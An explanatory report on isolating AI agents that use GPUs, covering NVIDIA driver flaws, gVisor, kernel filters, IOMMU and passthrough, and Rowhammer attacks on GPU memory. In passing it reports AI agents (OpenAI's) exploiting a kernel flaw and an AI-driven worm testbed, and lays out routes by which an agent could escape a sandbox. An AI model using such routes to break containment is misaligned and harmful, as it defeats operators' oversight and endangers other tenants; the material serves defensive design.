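NVIDIA publishes driver fixes in batches, and the October 2025 batch fixed nine flaws, five of them rated high severity, according to heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. Bastide (2025), writing for the security company Quarkslab, described two flaws in NVIDIA's Linux kernel modules that an unprivileged local process could trigger, and demonstrated reading and writing kernel memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23280* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, gives one of the two a score of 7.0, the bottom of the "high" range, so an operator who hurried only for critical flaws would have left it unpatched.

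The next bulletin, in January 2026, covered at least five flaws, based on the identifiers in Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). For the May batch, TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* gives a count of 14, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) gives 15. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, the worst was a use-after-free error in the Linux driver, scored 8.8, that could allow code execution and privilege escalation.

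CVE-2026-24190, another driver flaw from May, was a missing authorisation check rather than a memory error, so rewriting the driver in a memory-safe language would not by itself have prevented it. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, an attack needs only local access and low privileges, with no action by another user.

Cybersecurity Help labels all 15 of the May flaws as low severity, perhaps because an attacker must already be running code on the machine. The lower rating is reasonable for an office computer, but not for a machine that deliberately runs agent-written code, because the agent already meets that condition.

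The bulletin of 30 September 2026 was far larger, with 114 flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) attributes 98 of them to the display driver, 63 rated high and 35 medium. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) attributes the other 16 to the vGPU software and gives overall totals of one critical, 76 high and 37 medium. By subtraction, the vGPU software had one critical flaw, 13 high and two medium. The critical flaw scored 9.9 and affected the Linux vGPU manager, the host software that lets virtual machines share a GPU.

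These totals combine Windows, Linux and firmware, so no single server had all 114 flaws. The increase from about 15 to 114 does not show that the driver became worse, since a more thorough search would also raise the count. Given these figures, an operator should still expect more flaws in the driver installed today.

On 7 December 2026 NVIDIA published another driver vulnerability, CVE-2026-65152, with a severity score of 8.8. *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026) reports that the Linux driver checked permissions incorrectly, so a local user without administrator rights, but with access to the GPU's device interfaces, could alter memory that the driver shares with the host and should have kept write-protected. NVIDIA fixed it in versions 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04. A process that is granted the GPU device gets the access this attack requires.

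On 6 December, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced that intruders had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's drivers to breach containers in its Gwangju region and install malware. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) adds that the company found traces of outside communication involving customer instances on a compromised hypervisor. NHN Cloud logged the first intrusion attempt on 29 November. According to the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (2026), the company says no data was stolen, whereas ThreatRoundup reports that the company has not confirmed a theft of personal data and is sending data leak notices to affected customers. NHN Cloud has not disclosed which driver flaws the intruders used, so it is unclear whether an available update would have stopped them.

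### Arm and Qualcomm drivers on phones

Android phones have long had to give apps from many strangers access to the GPU, which most apps need to draw the screen. Agents now bring this problem to servers. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) reports that most exploits of Android kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU. They mainly attack the interface between the unprivileged part of the driver, which runs inside the app, and the part in the kernel. Metzger and colleagues cite Google's finding that GPU drivers accounted for four of the nine Android privilege-escalation zero-days (flaws that attackers used before a fix existed) recorded in 2023.

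Google worked with Arm on the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are in about 45% of Android devices. Qualcomm's driver for its Adreno GPUs has also had security flaws. One of them, CVE-2023-33107, let a program corrupt memory through an ioctl, and Qualcomm warned in 2023 that attackers might already be using it against selected targets.

Arm, Qualcomm and NVIDIA all let unprivileged programs send complicated requests to a driver with kernel privileges, and attackers have exploited that arrangement on phones for years. The phone exploits are little help in estimating how many flaws an NVIDIA server driver contains, because the code is different, but the server driver is exposed in the same way. Less evidence has been published on NPU drivers, but that is not a good reason to assume they are safer.

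### How gVisor forwards GPU requests

gVisor puts another program between the agent and the host's kernel. The program, called the sentry, reimplements much of Linux in the Go language and runs on the host as a restricted process. When an application in the sandbox makes a system call, the sentry handles it and makes calls of its own to the host only when it needs to. A component called nvproxy extends this to NVIDIA GPUs.

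An operator has to turn nvproxy on. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that the sandbox then offers only /dev/nvidiactl, /dev/nvidia-uvm and the numbered GPU files, without the files for MIG partitions, display modes and Linux's graphics system. NVIDIA divides its driver's features into groups called driver capabilities, and nvproxy allows only "compute" and "utility" by default. The operator can add "graphics" and "video", but this exposes more of the host driver.

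A request from the agent then goes through these steps.

1. The agent's program makes an ioctl on one of the GPU files, and gVisor diverts the call to the sentry.
2. The sentry looks for code that handles this request for the installed driver version. If there is none, the request fails.
3. The sentry copies the parameter block into its own memory, along with any blocks to which it points.
4. It replaces the program's memory addresses and file descriptors with its own equivalents.
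5. It makes a new ioctl to the host driver through its own handle. A seccomp filter on the sentry blocks any ioctl that gVisor does not support.
6. The host driver carries out the request, and the sentry copies the results back to the program.

The seccomp filter is there in case an attacker takes over the sentry itself. According to gVisor's *package nvproxy*, the filter's rules depend on which driver capabilities the operator has enabled.

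Copying and translating parameters requires knowing the exact layout of every parameter block, and NVIDIA does not promise to keep these layouts the same between releases. If a new driver moved one field by eight bytes, the sentry might read a length as an address. gVisor therefore requires the driver to match a supported version exactly, and its supported versions follow those that Google's Kubernetes service offers. An operator can force gVisor to use an older layout, but this is unsupported. gVisor's guidance is to install driver updates promptly, but an operator cannot safely install a corrected driver until gVisor supports that version.

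The sentry does not reproduce the driver's logic, so a supported request still runs the same driver code in the host's kernel. The agent can therefore reach flaws in that code through gVisor, but not flaws in requests that nvproxy leaves out. People outside NVIDIA cannot easily tell how many flaws are of each kind. gVisor's designers wanted to estimate how many past NVIDIA flaws stricter parameter checks could have blocked, but found that NVIDIA had published too little about them.

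The checks also have gaps. In *nvproxy*, a proposed change to gVisor's code, ibondarenko1 notes that the sentry had specific handlers for 183 control commands but forwarded two other kinds without examining their contents. The proposal would make the sentry reject both kinds.

A larger limit is that most of what an agent sends to a GPU never passes through an ioctl. Programs use ioctls to set up regions of memory, then exchange data and commands with the GPU through those regions. The sentry does not inspect the code that runs on the GPU, and gVisor does not validate the buffers that the GPU uses for DMA. When gVisor introduced GPU support, Perot acknowledged in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (2023) that the driver and hardware, not gVisor, enforce isolation on the GPU. The sentry therefore has little control over the first step of an attack like that of Lin and colleagues,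 which begins by corrupting GPU memory.

gVisor still protects the rest of the host's kernel, which is where the flaw lay that OpenAI's agents exploited on 19 July. gVisor also describes the cost to GPU programs as negligible, because the heavy work happens on the GPU and in shared memory.

### What seccomp, Landlock and SELinux can refuse

A full proxy is a lot of software to maintain, and many sandboxes rely on filters in the Linux kernel instead. A seccomp filter can check a system call's number and argument values, but it cannot read memory that those arguments point to. It can therefore allow or block the NVIDIA driver's general control request, but not individual commands inside it. It also cannot determine which device a handle belongs to, because a handle is only a small number.

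Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program without root access restrict itself, mainly by file path. Since Linux 6.10, it can also block ioctls on device files. The restriction treats nearly all of a driver's ioctls as a group, so an operator can allow or block them for a GPU file but cannot allow only the ones CUDA needs. Handles the program opened before applying the restriction are unaffected.

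SELinux, which attaches security labels to processes and files, can combine the two kinds of rule by letting an administrator list the ioctl numbers that processes with one label may use on files with another. Google and Arm used this on Android, sorting the Mali driver's requests into three groups: requests that ordinary apps need, requests for profiling, and requests that apps shouldn't normally send, such as obsolete ones and ones for driver development. The Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering* describes a rule that blocks the last group and limits profiling to developers' tools and apps marked as debuggable.

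Google introduced the policy gradually, because a filter that blocks a necessary request breaks the app. It first applied the policy to selected system apps, monitored the logs for requests that the policy would have denied, and later made the filter the default. Arm now publishes the categories with its driver. gVisor's developers had no such list for NVIDIA, so they built one by running many GPU programs and recording their requests.

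| Mechanism | Limits ioctls by device file | Limits them by request number | Checks parameters in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | No | Yes | No |
| Landlock | Yes | No | No |
| SELinux | Yes | Yes | No |
| gVisor's nvproxy | Yes | Yes | For many supported requests |

A filter suits agents that make predictable requests. An agent that runs a fixed PyTorch program will probably send the same kinds of request each time, so an operator can record them during a trial run and block the rest. An agent that tunes GPU code is harder to filter because it may need the profiling requests that Google withholds from ordinary apps.

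### Moving the work to another process

An operator could keep the device files away from the agent by having a helper process make CUDA calls for it. The agent would then have to exploit a flaw in the helper before it could send arbitrary requests to the driver. But a helper useful for GPU programming would still have to run the agent's code on the GPU, and an attacker who took over the helper would gain its handles to the device files.

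Metzger and colleagues instead moved most of Panfrost, an open-source driver for Mali GPUs, out of the kernel and into an ordinary process. An attacker who exploits a flaw in this part of the driver gains control of that process, but not kernel privileges. They kept the code that manages the GPU page tables in a small, separately vetted part of the kernel, out of such an attacker's reach. They also kept the code that must respond quickly to the GPU in the kernel, inside restricted programs.

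In the experiments, computing benchmarks took 7.9% longer on average with this design and graphics benchmarks took 5.5% longer, although developers have usually expected it to be slow. The worst computing benchmark took 48.2% longer. A second version used CHERI, a processor extension that enforces limits on each pointer, and reduced the average slowdowns to 6% and 5%. The prototype ran on Morello, an experimental Arm processor, with a mobile GPU, so the slowdown for NVIDIA's larger driver on a busy server is unknown. Passthrough already lets operators move NVIDIA's driver out of the host's kernel.

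### Whether a GPU weakens OpenShell's other controls

OpenShell enforces its file and system-call rules with Landlock and seccomp. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026) claims that OpenShell's --gpu option "does not modify or relax any aspect of the declared policy". NVIDIA reasons that the option allocates hardware, while a separate file sets the security policy.

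Without --gpu, an agent in an OpenShell container cannot open NVIDIA's device files, so it cannot reach flaws in NVIDIA's ioctl code. When the operator adds --gpu, the proxy still refuses the same network addresses and Landlock still protects the same private directories, but the agent can send requests to a driver in the host's kernel. If one of those requests exploits a flaw such as CVE-2026-65152, the agent may gain control of the kernel that enforces Landlock, seccomp and the limits on its account. It could then also bypass the proxy.

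NVIDIA's claim can therefore be true of the policy file and still mislead an operator about the risk. Even as a claim about the policy file, it needs qualifying, because CUDA cannot work unless the sandbox lets the agent open the GPU's device files and make ioctls on them. Either the existing policy already allowed this or OpenShell has to allow it when it adds the GPU. When OpenShell gives the GPU to a virtual machine instead, the driver runs in the guest's kernel, and NVIDIA's claim is easier to defend.

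OpenShell's controls have also had flaws. On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA published fixes for 18 flaws in OpenShell and a related product, NemoClaw, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Two in OpenShell had severity scores of 9.9, and one of those let an attacker escape the sandbox. Another flaw, rated high-severity, let traffic bypass rules on web requests. Operators who left the GPU off would also have needed these updates.

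### How much filtering and prompt updates help

NVIDIA could reply, with good support, that every sandbox depends on a kernel with undiscovered flaws, and that filtering requests and updating promptly keep the additional risk from a GPU small. Google points out that blocking a request also protects against undiscovered flaws in the code that handles it. Updating promptly would have dealt with Bastide's two flaws. INCIBE's entry for one of them dates from 10 October 2025, and Bastide published the demonstration on 14 October, after NVIDIA had released the fix. An operator who updated within those four days had the fix before anyone could learn the method from the article.

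Four days is a short time to update the driver on a busy GPU server. OSG warns that some driver updates require administrators to restart GPU workloads or reboot the machine, which could interrupt a training run that has been going for a week. These interruptions can be frequent, since the December 2026 bulletin came less than ten weeks after the September one. Agents that can adapt a published exploit, as OpenAI's did, may also leave administrators less time to update.

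OSG advises administrators to start with shared GPU machines and those that run untrusted workloads. A server where agents run their own GPU code beside other people's jobs fits both descriptions. On the day a bulletin comes out, the server's operator can end the agents' GPU containers, start no new ones, let the trusted jobs finish, and then update the driver. This cuts off the agents' access to the vulnerable driver without interrupting the trusted jobs.

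## What the IOMMU does and does not confine

Even with a corrected driver, the agent still partly controls a device that reads and writes host memory, so the operator also depends on the IOMMU. Intel's version is VT-d, AMD's is AMD-Vi and Arm's is the SMMU. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* treats DMA as the greatest risk a device poses to a system, ahead of its registers and interrupts.

DMA confinement means that a device can reach only the host memory pages that privileged software has mapped for it, and only in the ways the mapping allows. This limits the device, not the program using it. An IOMMU normally applies one set of tables to a whole GPU, so two agents that take turns on the GPU share those tables. If the driver maps a page for one agent's transfer, the GPU can also reach that page while it runs the other agent's code. Only the GPU page table prevents the second agent from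 accessing the page.

### One transfer allowed and one refused

Suppose a GPU has to write a 64-byte result to the host. The driver has reserved a 4-kilobyte page at physical address 0x7A3C5000 and configured the IOMMU to let this GPU read and write the page using a different address, the device address 0x10002000. (The addresses are invented, and 0x marks a number in base 16.)

The agent's program uses a virtual address, which the GPU page table translates to the device address 0x10002040. The GPU then sends a write request containing its identifier over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects it to the rest of the machine. The IOMMU uses the identifier to find the right table, looks up the page that starts at 0x10002000, and finds that it maps to 0x7A3C5000 and allows writes. It adds the offset 0x40, and the 64 bytes arrive at 0x7A3C5040.

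Now suppose a corrupted entry in the GPU page table makes the GPU request 0x7A3C6000, the next physical page, where the kernel keeps a list of user privileges. The IOMMU treats this number as a device address too, finds no entry for it in its table for the GPU, and blocks the request. The host's kernel can then log a fault. Knowing a page's physical address does not help an attacker if the page isn't mapped for the GPU.

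The IOMMU controls access by whole pages, so a driver that shares a 512-byte message with the GPU also exposes the other 3,584 bytes of that page. The IOMMU also does not check the contents of pages, so a GPU with write access to a page can write any data there.

Looking up every request in full would be slow. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that an IOMMU keeps recent translations in a cache, the IOTLB, and reads its tables from host memory only when a translation is not cached. To withdraw the GPU's access to a page, the kernel therefore has to delete the table entry and clear the cached copy. Linux can postpone the clearing to save time. Until the copy is cleared, the GPU may still be able to reach a page that the kernel has already put to another use. A stricter setting clears the cache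 at once but is slower.

### Translation that is off, or on without limits

On an Intel server, an administrator has to enable VT-d in the firmware settings and the IOMMU in the operating system, according to OpenStack's *Attaching physical PCI devices to guests*. If either is off, the refused request in the example would succeed. Linux also has a mode that gives a program direct use of a device without an IOMMU. The setting's name includes "unsafe", and the device files it creates have names beginning with "noiommu". An operator who sees such a file on a machine that runs agents should find out who needed it.

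Song and colleagues turned off IOMMU translation as an experimental control, which removed a timing signal between two GPUs caused by IOMMU lookups. Turning it off as a defence would close this leak but remove DMA confinement, which prevents much larger ones.

Identity mapping is a harder problem to notice, because a check that tests only whether the IOMMU is enabled will pass. It gives every physical page a device address equal to its physical address, so the GPU's request for 0x7A3C6000 would match an entry and go through. Operators choose identity mapping because it makes DMA faster.

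Linux calls this "passthrough" mode and turns it on with the boot option iommu=pt. Assigning a GPU to a virtual machine is also called passthrough, but it requires translation. When Linux assigns a GPU to a VM, it gives the device a restricted table even if the host booted with iommu=pt. Identity mapping therefore matters most for agents in containers, whose GPU stays under the host's driver. An operator can check a GPU's mode by reading the "type" file in its numbered directory under /sys/kernel/iommu_groups. The file contains "identity" if the GPU has identity mapping, and a value beginning with "DMA" if the IOMMU translates its requests.

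### Devices in one group, and traffic that avoids the root

PCIe devices form a tree. The root complex at the top connects them to the CPU and memory, and the switches and bridges below it each serve several devices. The IOMMU sits at the root, so it can check only the requests that reach the root.

A request from one device to another may not pass through the IOMMU. If two GPUs are connected to the same switch, the switch can send a request from one directly to the other. These peer-to-peer transfers are useful in training, where GPUs constantly exchange results, but they also mean that a hostile GPU might write to a neighbour's memory or control registers without the IOMMU checking the request. Host memory is not directly exposed, but an attacker who takes control of the neighbour can also reach the host pages that GPU is permitted to access.

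Access Control Services (ACS) is a PCIe feature that makes switches send requests between devices up to the root complex, where the IOMMU can check them. Some hardware lacks ACS, and some operators turn it off because the longer route slows multi-GPU training. Turning it off is sensible on a server where one team runs its own code on every GPU, but not on one where an agent has one GPU and other users have the rest.

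Linux sorts devices into IOMMU groups, each of which is the smallest set of devices that the machine can isolate from all the others. Two devices may share a group because a bridge above them lacks ACS, because they are parts of one card with a private route between them, or because an older type of bridge makes their requests appear to come from the bridge itself. A graphics card, for example, often includes an audio controller that sends sound to the monitor, and the GPU and the controller usually share a group.

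An IOMMU group must be assigned to a VM as a whole. Linux refuses to hand over a GPU until the host's drivers have released every other device in its group, except those that pose no conflict, such as a bridge without a driver. If the GPU shares a group with the network card that the host depends on, the operator has to move one of them to another slot or give up on assigning the GPU to a VM. Hobbyists sometimes use an unofficial kernel patch that splits groups by assuming isolation that the hardware does not guarantee. Using the patch on a machine that runs untrusted code defeats the purpose of the groups.

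### Translations kept on the GPU, and NVLink

Address Translation Services (ATS) lets a device request a translation from the IOMMU in advance and cache it. The device can then send a request that already contains a physical address, marked as translated, and the IOMMU generally allows it without another lookup. This saves time, but it relies on the GPU to mark only addresses that the IOMMU gave it. An attacker who controls the GPU could mark any address as translated.

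An ordinary CUDA program cannot set the mark. An attacker would first have to take over the GPU's firmware or find a flaw in its hardware, so ATS matters most once the attacker controls the GPU, because it would then let them control host memory too. Linux does not enable ATS for devices it considers untrusted, such as those plugged into an external port, but a GPU in an internal slot normally counts as trusted. The boot option pci=noats turns ATS off, and hardware that works without ATS loses only some speed.

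NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, carries data from one GPU's memory to another's over wires separate from PCIe, so neither the IOMMU nor ACS affects it. On servers that route NVLink through switches, the operator can divide the GPUs into partitions that cannot exchange data. The operator has to set these partitions from outside the agent's sandbox. This is especially important with passthrough, because the VM's kernel controls its GPU's end of the link.

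Someone also has to check which physical links connect the GPUs. According to a machine-written summary of *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*, a 2025 conference talk by Matthew Braun, the cloud company's director of security, Fly.io discovered NVLink cables that data-centre staff had installed without authorisation. If the summary is right, GPUs that the company's configuration treated as separate were physically connected, and no software setting would have revealed this to someone who wasn't looking for it.

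### How a virtual machine gets a whole GPU

Linux usually gives a VM a GPU through VFIO, a part of the kernel that lets an ordinary program operate a device directly while the IOMMU limits which memory the device can access. Arm's *PCIe I/O virtualization* defines the result as a guest that runs the device's driver without the host intervening. Assigning a GPU this way takes five steps.

1. The administrator unbinds the GPU from the host's NVIDIA driver. Programs on the host can no longer use it.
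2. The administrator binds the GPU, and any other device in its group that needs it, to a stub driver called vfio-pci. The stub does not know how to run a GPU. It only offers the device's registers, memory regions and interrupts to whichever program opens it.
3. The hypervisor opens the group's file, such as /dev/vfio/26. The administrator can make an unprivileged account the owner of this file, so the hypervisor need not run as root.
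4. The hypervisor asks VFIO to map the VM's memory for the GPU. It chooses device addresses that match the addresses the guest kernel already uses, so the guest can program the GPU as if it were on a physical machine.
5. The guest starts, finds a GPU on its PCIe bus and loads NVIDIA's driver.

Unbinding can fail if something on the host is still using the GPU. NVIDIA's driver for Dynamic Resource Allocation, the Kubernetes mechanism for requesting devices, automates the switch to vfio-pci for VMs. According to Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, it first turns off the GPU's persistence mode, which keeps the NVIDIA driver loaded between jobs, and turns it back on afterwards. With versions older than 0.4.0, the administrator has to stop the service responsible for persistence mode by hand.

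The main gain is that a driver flaw such as CVE-2026-65152 now gives the agent control of the guest's kernel instead of the host's. This holds even if the host runs the same flawed driver for its other GPUs, because the agent has no device file for sending requests to that driver.

When a GPU is passed through to a VM, the IOMMU allows it to reach all of the VM's memory and nothing else on the host. Inside the VM there is usually no second IOMMU, so an agent that can misdirect the GPU may be able to overwrite the guest kernel without finding a driver flaw. Operators should therefore assume the agent can take over the guest kernel, and should enforce network rules and keep logs outside the VM.

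The host still depends on the hypervisor, the GPU and the GPU's firmware. The firmware is more exposed than it would be with a container, where the host's driver decides which commands to send. If an attacker altered the firmware, the changes might even remain when the GPU is assigned to the next VM.

### Why Firecracker has left GPUs out

Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for running microVMs, starts VMs quickly and packs many of them onto one host. Firecracker's *[PCIe] Community Guidelines and Roadmap* (2024) explains that passthrough interferes with this packing and with Firecracker's security model.

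The packing problem comes from the fourth step above. A hypervisor usually supplies physical memory only when a guest first uses it, so a host with 256 gigabytes might run 150 VMs of 4 gigabytes each, as long as most use much less than their allowance. However, a GPU may send a DMA request to any part of the guest's memory at any time, so every page must already be in physical memory. Firecracker would therefore have to allocate all 4 gigabytes for each VM with a GPU, and the host could hold at most 64 of them.

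The roadmap mentions ATS, with a companion feature for requesting missing pages, as one possible remedy. This would save memory but require trusting the GPU more to use translations correctly. Another option is a virtual IOMMU, through which the guest would specify which pages to use for DMA.

Firecracker's maintainers expected the security review to be one of the biggest hurdles, because passthrough changes Firecracker's threat model. They noted that a passed-through device can reach all of the guest's memory and must be cleared before another VM gets it. They were also planning to remove guest memory from the host kernel's address space to protect against attacks on the CPU, and did not yet know whether DMA would be compatible with this. Firecracker can normally save a running VM to disk and resume it later, but it cannot save the internal state of a physical GPU.

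The project has since come closer to supporting GPUs. In 2025 Firecracker adopted the --enable-pci option, proposed by the contributor bchalios, but it applies only to virtual devices such as emulated disks and network cards. In April and May 2026, another contributor, ShadowCurse (2026), wrote changes that add basic VFIO passthrough and list GPUs among the devices it could serve. According to the accompanying documentation, "IOMMU is mandatory", all devices in a group must go to the same VM, and snapshots are ruled out. The automated tests use solid-state drives, not GPUs.

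Those changes were still awaiting acceptance on 12 June 2026. The release notes for Firecracker 1.16.0, which came out the same month, list a preview feature for adding virtual PCI devices to a running VM, but not passthrough of physical devices. A sandbox vendor that advertises both Firecracker and GPUs should be able to explain how it combines them. It may use a different hypervisor for GPU work, as Fly.io did.

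### Fly.io and a testbed for AI worms

Fly.io runs customers' containers inside small VMs on its own servers, normally with Firecracker. For GPU customers, it switched to Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program from Intel that supports passthrough. The company's 2025 post *We Were Wrong About GPUs* says that GPUs "terrified our security team". The post calls a GPU nearly the worst possible peripheral because GPUs combine heavy DMA in several directions with computation the customer controls.

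Fly.io rejected NVIDIA's recommended route, a standard Kubernetes cluster in which GPU customers would share one Linux kernel. It also spent months trying and failing to give each VM a slice of a GPU, at one point editing NVIDIA's closed-source driver by hand so that it would identify Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU, a more common hypervisor. MIG did not help either because, as far as Fly.io could tell, programs reach a MIG partition through the host's driver, and it is not a PCIe device that a hypervisor can pass to a VM. Fly.io therefore gave customers whole GPUs.

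The company put GPUs in dedicated servers that ran no other workloads, and it paid two security firms, Atredis and Tetrel, to assess the design. Dedicated servers limit the damage if a customer gets past the IOMMU, because the only other customers on the machine are those who also rent GPUs, but they don't protect those customers from one another. The servers also stood idle more often than ordinary ones, which made them less cost-effective. The post reports that the assessments took time and money but not what they found, so it is better evidence of what a careful provider thought necessary than of whether the result was secure.

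Fly.io attributes the product's failure mainly to weak demand, saying that most developers wanted answers from a language model and could get them from another company's endpoint. In the forum post *GPU migration*, a customer reports an email from Fly.io announcing the end of its GPU service on 31 July 2026.

Passthrough also appears in a setting closer to that of a hostile agent. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a network of 33 VMs in which an AI-driven worm tried to gain root and copy itself. Their containment plan put every important control on the hypervisor's host, out of the agent's reach. The design gave five of the VMs a GPU by passthrough, with each GPU in an IOMMU group that contained no other device.

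They list the IOMMU among the remaining weak points and estimate that an escape through it would take three steps: getting past the IOMMU, using DMA to take over the host, and changing the host's firewall. The first step is by far the hardest, because anyone who can write to arbitrary host memory can alter the kernel, which includes the firewall. The worm did not escape, but this is little evidence about the security of passthrough, because the main experiments ran without physical GPUs in the VMs and the agent's demonstrated attacks were on applications and operating systems, not on the hypervisor or hardware.

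Guan and colleagues add that cloud providers avoid direct passthrough for untrusted workloads, which is too broad. It is true of services built on Firecracker, but Fly.io sold passthrough GPUs to the public. In a 2026 announcement, *Release 12 “Thebe” is here*, the cloud platform company Unikraft offers GPUs on hosts configured for passthrough and suggests using one for an agent that operates a browser. This is a weaker counterexample than Fly.io, because the feature is for enterprise customers, who may trust everything on their hosts. Still, a provider's use of passthrough is not in itself a sign of carelessness. An operator can learn more by asking who else uses the same server and whether the GPU has an IOMMU group to itself.

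### "The IOMMU is on, so host memory is safe"

This inference needs at least five premises, and their truth depends on where the driver runs.

| Premise | GPU used from a container | GPU passed to a VM |
|---|---|---|
| The IOMMU restricts this GPU | False under identity mapping | True, unless the operator uses the no-IOMMU mode |
| It checks every request to host memory | Doubtful if ATS is on and the GPU is compromised | The same |
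| The GPU cannot do harm through the pages it may write to | False | True for the host, if the hypervisor handles guest memory safely |
| The attacker cannot change the mappings | True until a driver flaw gives control of the host's kernel | True until the attacker escapes from the VM |
| DMA is the attacker's only route to host memory | False, because the agent also sends requests to the driver | False, because the guest also sends requests to the hypervisor |

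An operator can confirm the first two premises by checking settings. The third is about software, and it fails when the driver runs on the host. The GPUBreach attack demonstrated this by corrupting driver data in pages that the GPU had permission to write, while the IOMMU worked correctly.

A hypervisor also reads memory that the GPU can write to, since the guest's requests for disk and network access pass through the guest's own memory. But hypervisor developers expect a hostile guest and write code to check this data, whereas a driver may lack such checks if its developers trusted the card. Moving the driver into the VM helps because a missing check in the driver then endangers only the guest.

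The last two premises fail together in a container. An agent that takes over the host's kernel through an ioctl flaw can change the mappings, but it does not need to, because its code runs on the CPU, which the IOMMU does not restrict.

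## Bit flips in GPU memory and the loss of isolation

The controls described so far all depend on records in memory. The GPU page table, the IOMMU's tables and the kernel's record of who is root are stored bits, and the hardware acts on whatever values they hold. Memory integrity means that stored data changes only through permitted writes. Access control decides which writes are permitted, but it can't guarantee integrity, because a fault in a memory chip can alter a record that nobody has written to. Even with a careful device grant and a flawless driver, isolation fails if a process can change these tables.

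An agent can cause such faults on some GPUs just by reading its own memory.

### How reading one row changes another

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which holds each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes each row at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. Activating a row also makes the cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighboring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. This effect is called Rowhammer. Researchers first reported it publicly in 2014, in memory used by CPUs.

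*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured how many row activations it takes to flip a bit in GPU memory. On most of the cards tested, the median was about 11,000, compared with a reported minimum of about 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory. Memory makers have added a defence called target row refresh, which detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly bypassed it.

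A Rowhammer program reads only its own memory, so the GPU page table permits every read. The bit flips occur in a neighbouring row, which may belong to another process or to the driver.

### Why page tables make a good target

NVIDIA GPUs store their page tables in the same memory chips as users' data. Suppose an entry maps one of an agent's virtual pages to page 100 of the card's memory, which is 1100100 in binary. If the fourth bit from the right flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 1101100, or 108. The agent's next access to that virtual page goes to page 108, and the GPU cannot detect that the driver never assigned page 108 to the agent.

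The result depends on what page 108 holds. If it holds ordinary data, the agent may be able to read or damage that data. If it holds part of the agent's own page table, the agent can edit the entries as though they were its own data, and so redirect its accesses without any more bit flips.

Most flips can't be used for this. A flip has to land in the right part of an entry and change the number to a useful value. Hu and colleagues found that 9.2% of the flips they observed met their requirements. An attacker therefore searches a card for weak cells before attacking, and the search is faster on a card whose bits flip often.

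### From eight flips to all of host memory

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. The researchers tested four memory banks of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, for about 30 hours and found eight flips. They used these flips to damage the weights of a machine-learning model on the same card, which made its answers less accurate. The low number of flips suggested that graphics memory resists Rowhammer fairly well. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction.

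Hu and colleagues then tested 25 cards for six hours each. They found flips on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000s and on none of the eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, which are a generation newer. The vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte tested but ranged from 233 to 4,051, so testing one card doesn't reliably predict the result for another of the same model.

The researchers also turned a bit flip into read and write access to all of the host's memory. This took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials, not counting the earlier search for a suitable flip. In the demonstration, the victim program printed the address of its secret so that the researchers could check the result. An attacker would have to search memory for the secret, which this access allows.

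Wan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeForge*, independently reached host memory and gained root. Their best results came from a GeForce RTX 3060, an ordinary desktop card. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on an RTX A6000. A developer's desktop, where a coding agent is likely to run, may well contain a card like the RTX 3060.

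GDDRHammer and GeForge both reached host memory with the IOMMU off, which is the default BIOS setting according to press coverage quoted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). Turning the IOMMU on would have been a good defense against these two attacks.

### The buffers that the driver trusted

GPUBreach, the Toronto attack that gave an unprivileged program a root shell, worked even with the IOMMU enabled. It altered the buffers through which the GPU sends messages to the driver. Normally only the card's management processor and memory management unit write to these buffers, and the driver treated the values in them as correct.

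In NVIDIA's driver, Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where an unchecked number from these buffers set the length of a copy, the limit of a loop or a position in an array. Some places had checks, but only in debugging builds. In the attack, the GPU supplied a message length larger than the driver's own buffer, so the driver copied past the end of that buffer and overwrote kernel data that the GPU could not have reached by itself.

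Lin and colleagues ran the demonstration with error correction off and assumed that an attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by other means. The GPU needed a reset afterwards, although the host kept running normally. The part of the attack against the host worked on driver versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

The researchers also tried the attack on the driver with a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card. Neither card produced real bit flips, so they simulated them, and the attack still worked. The missing checks are therefore a weakness even on a card that resists Rowhammer, because an attacker who took control of the GPU in some other way could also exploit them.

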